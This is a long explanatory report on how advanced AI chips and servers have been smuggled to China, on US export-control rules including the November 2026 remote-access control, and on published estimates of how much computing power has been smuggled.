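The seller, a Californian hardware company, was about to carry out a compliance review when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. Its staff replied that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February, the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. English allegedly tried again in April with a second Thai company and an order for another 500 servers, which also failed.

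The companies stopped the sale with simple checks. They read the names on an email and tried to confirm that the customer existed as described, even though $20 million had already arrived. The alleged conspirators were also careless. In a March 2024 chat that prosecutors have since published, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message meant for possible partners, and assured him that nobody could use the chat as evidence. Better-organised buyers may have passed similar checks, and those cases would be much less likely to be discovered.

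Prosecutors filed the criminal complaints in March 2026, more than two years after the first order fell through. The three defendants are presumed innocent.

### Shell companies and false labels

Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, and agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, worth about $7.6 million, for 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an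 alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had been shipped to China.

Lui allegedly misled the manufacturers about the destination, much as Company-1 did. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan who has pleaded guilty, also lied about the goods. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that his company, Hao Global, had been inactive for a decade when it began ordering H100s and H200s from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. It worked out of a vacant office suite. Over about seven months, the company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of the chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The shipping papers described the goods as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*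 (2025).

Hsu's purchases were sales between two American companies, so the supplier exported nothing and needed no licence. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the country unless the government licensed their export. Chip makers and distributors that mainly check foreign customers will miss buyers like him.

In a related case, prosecutors accuse a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do it in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

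### Fraud charges in Singapore

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with lying to server suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, executives of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user. Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. The police began investigating after an anonymous tip-off.

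In July 2026 prosecutors added charges of fraud and money laundering and charged four companies. The first four individual defendants had not entered pleas at that point, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. On 13 November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person over 917 servers, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two companies he helped run bought the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million.

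That is about $109,000 a server, well under half the price of the H100 servers in the Lui case. Some of the 917 probably had weaker chips or fewer of them, and the authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. They do not need to establish more, because a buyer who lies to a supplier to obtain goods commits fraud whatever the goods are and wherever they end up. A Singapore court can therefore convict without anyone finding a server in China.

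Finding out where the servers went has been harder. In Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which concerns a related inquiry, the ministry said that the police needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. It complained that Super Micro had given "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to American authorities had produced little. The company replied that it had engaged with every request from Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*

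### Seventy-two servers in Kuala Lumpur

On 5 June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport opened a consignment of "computer components" and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers had arrived by air from one Asian country and were waiting in the free trade zone to go to another. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) gives their value as 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million, including duties and taxes. Customs officials named neither the chip maker nor the destination, so it is only a reasonable guess that the servers were going to China.

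Hsu's paperwork described AI chips as "computer servers", and the paperwork in Kuala Lumpur described AI servers as computer components. Both descriptions are close enough to the truth to pass a quick inspection. To detect the error, a customs officer would have to open the box and read a model number, and even that can fail if the label is false.

### Smaller purchases

Court cases tend to involve large sums, but C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smaller transactions in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. In a September report, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000, which is roughly the price of one H100 server.

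C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were hidden in contracts worth millions of dollars and went through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it could count only chips that the records mention explicitly. That is very likely right, since most smugglers presumably omit the model number.

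| Case | Method | Place | Amount | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Pass-through buyer, false papers, repacking, dummy servers | United States and Taiwan to Southeast Asia, then China | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant yet to appear |
| 750-server order | False certification in a Thai company's name | United States to Thailand, allegedly meant for China | About $170 million ordered; none shipped | Three people charged |
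| Greg Lui | False papers, freight forwarders | United States to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | More than $300 million alleged | Indicted |
| Alan Hao Hsu | Shell company, misdeclaration | United States to Singapore and Malaysia, then Hong Kong and China | $160.8 million bought or sought; about $50 million arrived | Guilty plea |
| Aperia Group and others | False statements to suppliers | Singapore to Malaysia; later route not established | More than $100 million for 917 servers | Five people and six companies charged |
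| Kuala Lumpur airport | Servers declared as computer parts | One Asian country to another through Malaysia | About $13 million | Goods seized; investigation open |
| C4ADS trade records | Transshipment and resale | Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | About $13.4 million in 50 shipments | Research finding |
| C4ADS university records | Chips bundled into larger contracts | Buyers in China | $1.7 million for 56 chips | Research finding |

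### Who could have stopped the shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* on 13 May 2025, during the weeks when $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers was allegedly leaving for China. The guidance covers servers as well as chips, lists 11 warning signs and recommends checks on new customers. Several of the signs and checks match what the companies in these cases could have seen.

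| Who | What they saw or could have checked | BIS warning sign or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Could not verify the Thai end user of the 750 servers, and the sale failed | Check whether the customer's business fits the order |
| Server assembler | Super Micro's staff could have confirmed Company-1's leases with the landlords | The data centre cannot show that it has the power, cooling and space |
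| Distributor | Hsu's supplier could have looked into a long-inactive company with an empty office | The customer bought no such chips before October 2022, or its address is not a real place of business |
| Freight forwarder | Company-1's shipper put branded servers into plain boxes | The listed recipient is a logistics company with no use for AI chips |
| Customs | Malaysian officers opened a box of "components" | None, because the guidance is for companies |
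| Data-centre host | Company-1's supposed landlords could have said whether its servers were there | Get a written statement from the data centre, and visit it |

The seller is in the best position to act, because a cancelled order costs far less than an investigation in several countries, but it also has the most to lose by cancelling. In the Super Micro case, compliance staff apparently noticed the problem, and a co-founder was among those accused of overruling them. A second check by the chip maker would help, as it did with the Thai order, because a server company's executives cannot lift a hold that the chip maker has imposed. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in March that strict compliance was a top priority, but it also earns money from every server that ships.

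A data-centre host earns nothing from the sale of a server and can see whether it is running. If Company-1 had spent the whole $2.5 billion on B200 servers at $500,000 each, it would have had 5,000 servers drawing up to 70 megawatts before cooling. BIS recommends extra scrutiny starting at 10 megawatts. A site that size has a landlord and an electricity supplier, and a compliance officer could have called both. Even the replicas in the warehouse should have prompted questions, since few companies buy AI servers at these prices and leave them in storage.

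Some of the warning signs are too broad to be very useful. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another to customers that did and have since bought many more. Together they cover almost every growing AI company, honest or not, because the boom in demand began after that date. The signs about empty offices, logistics companies and missing electricity are more useful because an honest buyer can easily disprove them.

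The guidance mostly describes good practice. It does not require sellers to make site visits, but it says companies may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

### Whether a longer list of devices would have helped

All the main hardware in the American cases was already controlled, whether it was shipped as chips or as servers. If BIS had added laptops, cars and robots to the list in 2023, Hsu and Sun would still have pleaded guilty to the same crimes. The only obvious exception is the 150 of the 750 servers in the Thai order that did not contain a controlled chip. A lower threshold might have covered some of those.

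A longer list of controlled products could make such shipments harder to find. Customs officers in Kuala Lumpur already must pick out a few AI servers from a huge legitimate trade in electronics, and controlling more of that trade would give them more licences and declarations to check.

A better argument for wider coverage is that it would put duties on more companies. Many companies supply parts for a server or handle the finished machine, but only a few of their transactions require a licence. Empty server cases don't need one, for example, and somebody must have made or supplied the cases for the thousands of replicas in Company-1's warehouses. If those cases had been controlled, the supplier would have had a reason to ask why a customer wanted so many servers that did not work.

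More checks help if they are independent. Suppose each company in a chain has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a fraud. A smuggler then gets past one company 80 per cent of the time, but past all four in a chain only 41 per cent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But four companies that all rely on the same forged lease provide little more protection than one. A telephone call to Company-1's landlord might have stopped the company, but another signed certificate would not have.

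BIS can also impose duties on these companies without listing any new devices. The ban on selling an item while knowing of a violation also covers storing, transporting and forwarding it, so it applies to Company-1's logistics firm as much as to Super Micro. But because the ban requires knowledge, a forwarder that asks no questions is difficult to prosecute. In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS calls for stronger and consistently enforced verification requirements for intermediaries, and for chip makers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers.

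BIS could model a rule for server companies on the presumption it imposed on chip factories. A server company would have to treat any large order from a reseller as bound for China until the data centre's owner confirms that the machines have arrived and are running. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia partly serves this purpose, because BIS now reviews a sale there before the servers leave. It does not cover a domestic buyer like Hsu, whose purchases were not exports.

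A presumption would need a minimum order size to spare small customers, such as a university that wants a few dozen chips. If BIS set the minimum at $5 million, the rule would cover the 27 servers in the Lui case but not the shipments C4ADS found, which averaged $268,000. Smugglers could split their orders to stay below the minimum, but they would need many more front companies to move the volumes alleged in the Super Micro case.

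## Chinese-owned buyers abroad and rented computing power

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China. It can have a foreign subsidiary buy servers for a data centre in Malaysia, or it can rent time on servers that someone else has installed there. Its engineers send data over the internet and get back a trained model.

BIS has required licences for chip purchases by Chinese-owned buyers abroad since 2023. For most of that time, it treated renting computing power as outside the EAR. Its November 2026 rule on renting has started an argument about whether BIS has the power to regulate the practice.

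### The headquarters test

Under the headquarters test, an exporter selling to a buyer outside China needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The regulation published by BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad.

The test works well for a large Chinese company that operates abroad under its own name, but less well when the ownership is private or scattered. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a data-centre company in Singapore, the company has no parent, so it passes as long as its headquarters really are in Singapore. If three Chinese companies each hold 30 per cent of it, it is not obvious that any of them is the ultimate parent.

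### From May 2025 to May 2026

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the strongest chips, those under 3A090.a, into a new worldwide licence requirement in a different part of the EAR. The old provision kept the headquarters wording but now listed only weaker items, such as those under 3A090.b. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Taken literally, the two documents could mean that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a licence for the weaker chips but could buy H100s freely. BIS rejected this reading a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. BIS said the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never applied to sales to Chinese-owned companies.

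Officials therefore deny that there was ever a gap, and what lawyers wrote at the time gives them some support. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a summary of the May 2025 announcements, already listed companies with a parent in China among the buyers who still needed a licence.

Critics say that Chinese-owned companies abroad bought chips at scale during that year, whatever the rule meant. Crowell & Moring describe the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry, and BIS acknowledged that exporters had been asking questions. BIS also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice", which suggests it thought some chips had been bought. But there is no public count of chips sold this way, so the scale is uncertain.

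Both sides could be right, since officials are talking about what the law required and critics about what companies did. I expect BIS to have trouble punishing those sales severely, because a seller could argue that the agency left the question unresolved for a year.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and has no acknowledged Chinese parent. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia replied that it had found no reason to believe anybody had diverted the chips, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

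The legal position depends on facts that are still in dispute:

- If Megaspeed has a hidden Chinese parent, every sale to it needed a licence, even if all the chips are running in Southeast Asia.
- If it is a genuinely Singaporean company but sent servers on to China, the original sales may have been lawful and the reexports were not.
- If it is Singaporean, kept the chips and rented them to Chinese customers, it was doing what most export lawyers then considered legal.

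BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List in November 2026, citing concerns about diversion to China. The government can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. Singapore's police have also been investigating, and their trouble getting records from other countries shows why an exporter may not learn much from checking ownership papers.

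Megaspeed's origins also point to a weakness in the headquarters test. If a Chinese company sells its foreign subsidiary to the subsidiary's managers, the subsidiary's status under the test can change immediately while its staff and customers stay the same. According to National Law Review, BIS said in the preamble to the November rule that it was making data centres look into who owns or controls their customers partly to prevent "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

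### Affiliates of blacklisted companies

The Entity List normally applies only to the organisations it names. A subsidiary that is a separate legal entity is not on the list unless BIS adds it, so a listed company can set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it.

BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with what lawyers call the Affiliates Rule. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* explains that the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. A business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would be covered, because their stakes are added together.

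The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) warned that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted again. BIS has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*.

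For AI chips, the suspension matters less for Chinese companies than for listed companies based elsewhere, because the headquarters test covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. If Megaspeed's headquarters are in Singapore, the Entity List restrictions do not apply for now to a seventh affiliate that BIS did not name, even if Megaspeed owns all of it. BIS would have to discover that affiliate and list it separately.

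### Why renting was outside the rules

The EAR apply to items, and an export normally means moving an item or transmitting software or technology. When a Chinese company rents an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stays in its rack and the owner keeps it. BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the user receives no goods, software or technology from the provider.

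Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* says BIS had held that view for nearly twenty years. It made sense when cloud computing mostly meant storing files and running websites. Once AI came to depend on scarce chips, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions an early case in which the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia A100s through third parties. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, a rise that National Law Review links largely to data centres that served Chinese customers.

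One such deal shows the scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers, with about 2,300 chips, for a data centre where the Shanghai company INF Tech would use them. At 72 chips a rack and a TPP of 36,000 each, they come to

32 × 72 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million TPP,

or about as much as 5,200 H100s.

Renting always carried some risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military or weapons use. It also said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such a use. But both warnings required a military or weapons connection, so they did not cover ordinary commercial customers.

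### What section 744.24 requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, took effect on 19 November 2026. It still regulates hardware, but the licence depends on who will use that hardware remotely.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips or servers are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives, or will give, Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. "Chinese-owned" here is shorthand for companies that meet the headquarters test, which also covers companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

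The limit covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that sites are linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A provider therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between Johor and Jakarta and running them as one system.

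The control still applies after delivery. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese game developer. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer although no chip moves, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. For shipments made without a licence, the exporter has to warn the recipient about this requirement in advance.

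To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping. The exporter therefore no longer gains by not asking, as it largely still did under the general guidance on smuggling.

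The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Norwegian data centre might therefore have to ask its American tenant who buys the tenant's models. It is unclear whether all of the tenant's computing power would then count towards the limit, or only the part that serves the Chinese buyer.

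Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then is not enough. BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of computing power to which the deadline applies, though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that more than 12 million TPP would qualify.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content. Online shops and video apps need many chips for this, and BIS does not see the same threat in it. The exporter has to file a report, and the system must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations. Software that generates text or images does not qualify, so a Chinese video company that ran its recommender on 3,000 rented chips by day and trained a chatbot on them at night would lose the exception.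 The data centre may struggle to notice, because both jobs look like heavy use of the same chips.

### How much twelve million TPP buys

National Law Review uses a TPP of 15,832 for the H100, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A Chinese customer can therefore rent up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. With the newer B200, the limit is reached at 334 chips.

That is enough to train a serious model slowly, though it is tiny beside the largest data centres. According to DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. On 757 chips that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. V3 was a leading model when it came out at the end of 2024 but is now well behind the leaders. Training a current leading model would take far more chips or far more time.

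The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can access at once, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. A customer who rents 757 chips all year gets three times as much computing as one who rents 3,000 for a month, but only the second needs a licence. BIS probably cares about speed because a model that takes years to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Even so, a limit on chip-hours would better measure the total computing done.

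### One customer and several providers

A customer that wants 3,000 H100s, about 47.5 million TPP, could divide its order among several data centres. Whether this avoids the controls depends on how the data centres are related and on a separate, older provision. BIS now says that the 2023 headquarters test already covered shipments to any data centre where a Chinese-owned company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. That provision has no minimum size.

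| Arrangement | TPP for the customer at each site | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H100s at one foreign data centre | 47.5 million | Licence needed |
| 750 at each of four sites that one provider runs as a single system | 11.9 million, added together | Licence needed |
| 750 at each of four large, unconnected providers | 11.9 million | Probably no licence |
| 750 at each of four small providers with 1,000 chips each | 11.9 million | Licence needed on BIS's reading of the older test, because the customer uses 75 per cent |
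| 3,000 at a data centre in Texas | 47.5 million | Outside the control |

The third arrangement is the obvious weakness, because no provider exceeds the limit or necessarily knows about the others. If the customer connects the four sites with its own software and trains one model across them, BIS could argue that they have become linked data centres. But an exporter or operator needs a licence only if it knows the sites are being used this way, and the customer has no reason to tell it.

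Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, though the DiLoCo experiments on training with little communication suggest that it is getting easier. Running a finished model for many users is easier to divide among sites than training is, because each site can hold its own copy.

BIS could close much of this gap by having providers report their larger Chinese customers, so that it could add up what each one rents across providers. The reporting threshold would need to be well below the limit of 12 million TPP. If it were a tenth of the limit, or about 76 H100s, a company would have to rent from 40 providers to assemble 3,000 chips without being reported.

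According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is also unclear on whether a data centre must combine the computing power it rents to unrelated Chinese companies. If two such companies each rent 400 H100s from it, their combined total is 12.7 million TPP. A cautious operator will probably count the two together, and may turn away the second customer.

The Texas example follows from how BIS wrote the control, which applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. National Law Review notes that chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore face a licence requirement for chips in Kuala Lumpur but not, under this rule, for the same number in Dallas. American authorities can at least inspect the Dallas data centre and order it to stop, but the rule does not require the data centre to check its customers.

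### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether that law authorizes all of the November rule, since BIS appears to be regulating a service it previously said was not subject to the EAR. The firm also notes that BIS had lobbied for new legislation on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power.

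BIS's best argument is that the rule still regulates hardware. Nobody disputes that sending a server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, and BIS has long made licences depend on what a buyer will do with an item, such as use it for nuclear weapons or missiles. On this view, renting to a Chinese company is another restricted use. An agency can also ask Congress for explicit authority to head off lawsuits, without admitting that current law gives it none.

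That argument is strong for new shipments but weaker when the chips are already in place and only the operator's customers change. BIS can point out that the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use, but on that reading almost any decision about whom to serve becomes a transfer, and the old distinction between an item and a service largely disappears. The 90-day provision looks weaker still. WilmerHale observe that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences would lift, and the stated consequence of lacking a licence is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". That is a threat to cut off later supplies, which BIS can carry out without proving that the existing service was illegal.

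BIS's hardest claim to defend is that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule had always covered shipments on behalf of a Chinese company that would be a data centre's main remote user. It told companies in violation to report themselves. On that reading, the Indosat sale needed a licence if INF Tech was to use more than half of the data centre's computing power, although the Journal had described the arrangement as legal. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them at some length. BIS also invited comments in the October 2023 rule on how it should deal with rented computing, which would have been strange if the rule already covered a large part of it.

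Courts may take a long time to settle any of this. The 2018 law exempts BIS from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules, so the most likely test is a company challenging a BIS penalty in court. Most data-centre operators will want to avoid such a case because they need Nvidia's next chips. BIS's control over future supplies may therefore secure more compliance than its legal arguments.

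The government seems to have been divided. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually describe their own regulations this way, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the main question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives approved on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, over the internet or through cloud services, to items subject to the EAR. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version, but the Senate has not passed it. If the bill has not become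 law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to start again in both chambers.

The Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for the provisions on chips already installed abroad. It could also extend controls to data centres inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to clarify that export controls cover some foreign access to computing hosted there. BIS would still have to write rules under the new power, and it would face the same problem with customers who divide their orders.

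### Controlling use instead of devices

If BIS can control what happens in a data centre, it has less reason to control every product that might end up in one. A rule about use can treat a rack of 3,000 gaming laptops differently from the same laptop in a student's bedroom, without making the student's shop apply for a licence. A data centre operator also knows who pays to use its chips, which is more than a laptop seller usually knows about a customer's plans. The operator can cut off a tenant that turns out to be a front for someone else, whereas a chip that has reached Shenzhen can't be recovered.

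But section 744.24 counts only chips that are on the control list. Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card has a TPP of about 3,600 and falls under the consumer exemption. A data centre in Malaysia with 13,200 of these cards would have the same total TPP as 3,000 H100s. At the launch price of $999 each, the cards would cost about $13 million, less than many companies would pay for 500 H100s. The operator could rent them to a Chinese company without a licence under section 744.24, because their aggregate TPP under the rule would be zero. Like the converted gaming cards in China, they would be better suited to running models than to training large ones.

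Counting every processor once it is in a data centre, including those that were exempt when sold, might seem to solve the problem without affecting ordinary buyers, but BIS often has no authority over gaming cards that never pass through the United States. This is because TSMC makes the cards' processors in Taiwan and they are not on the chip list. The Remote Access Security Act would not change this, since it too covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS would still have to extend a list of devices first, to bring the cards under the EAR.

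It could do so without requiring a licence for each sale. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Germany, for example, is already subject to the EAR but usually needs no licence. Applying the same approach to the strongest gaming cards would let BIS act when somebody puts thousands of them in a data centre for a Chinese customer. Small foreign sellers would still have to learn that their goods were subject to American law, and allied governments may resent that reach even if no licence is needed.

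None of this helps with a data centre inside China. An operator there has no reason to show BIS its customer list, and BIS has little leverage over an operator that already has its chips. BIS has to decide whether to allow those sales before the hardware is shipped, so the device list and its thresholds still matter most for these buyers. Outside China, controls on use can achieve much of what a longer list would, provided that BIS has authority over the devices and somebody adds up how much computing power each customer rents.

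## How much gets through

No customs service counts smuggled chips, and prosecutors describe only the schemes they have found. Anyone who wants a total has to estimate the undetected cases from the known ones, much as tax authorities do with tax evasion.

In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by 8-bit speed, and a B200 counts as about 2.5 of them.

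Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supplier and reach a user in China. Epoch estimated the flow at each end and combined the two results.

### Chips that left the legitimate market

To estimate diversion, Epoch listed 12 alleged schemes from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. These alleged schemes involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered schemes.

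Epoch estimated that the servers Company-1 bought from Super Micro were equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment alleges that most of them went to China, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of them did. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch assumed that between none and all of the missing 50,000 chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, went to China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules.

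The midpoints of those ranges are about 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents. The ten smaller cases add roughly 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch also took off about a fifth in case the reports were inaccurate, which leaves 153,000. The rest of the calculation depends on how much smuggling ever comes to light:

total smuggled = 153,000 ÷ share detected.

| Share detected | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents |
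|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every input, gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the share detected. Epoch had no direct measurement of this share and used a central value of about 25 per cent, guided by estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It gives the upper limit for the share as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

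The price of a server matters much less. Epoch's figures imply that Company-1 paid about $31,000 per chip, including the server. At $281,000 for an H100 server and $500,000 for a B200 server, Epoch's 80,000 chips, split evenly between the two types, would have cost about $3.9 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Correcting for this would lower the 612,000 in the table to about 490,000.

The Lui case shows how long a large scheme can stay hidden. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors did not announce Lui's arrest until five months after Epoch published its list. At $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, which would make this the fourth-largest case on Epoch's list but add only 3 per cent to the list's total.

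### Chips on sale in China

China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls, so sellers can advertise them and reporters can count the sellers. Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one moves. For 2024 it used 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each. Taking rough midpoints on a logarithmic scale,

75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips.

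Epoch assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the year's total to around 146,000. It used wider ranges for 2025, partly because one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips while the H20 was blocked. The resale method gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

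Advertisements are poor evidence of how many chips sellers have. CNAS (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable, and a shipment advertised by two brokers would be counted twice.

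Epoch gave the diversion estimate more weight when combining the two estimates. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because averaging random draws from two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, but this much narrowing would be fully justified only if the two estimates had unrelated errors, and five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch's evidence on resale.

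Epoch estimates that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the computing power in the country at the median estimate, a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
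|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

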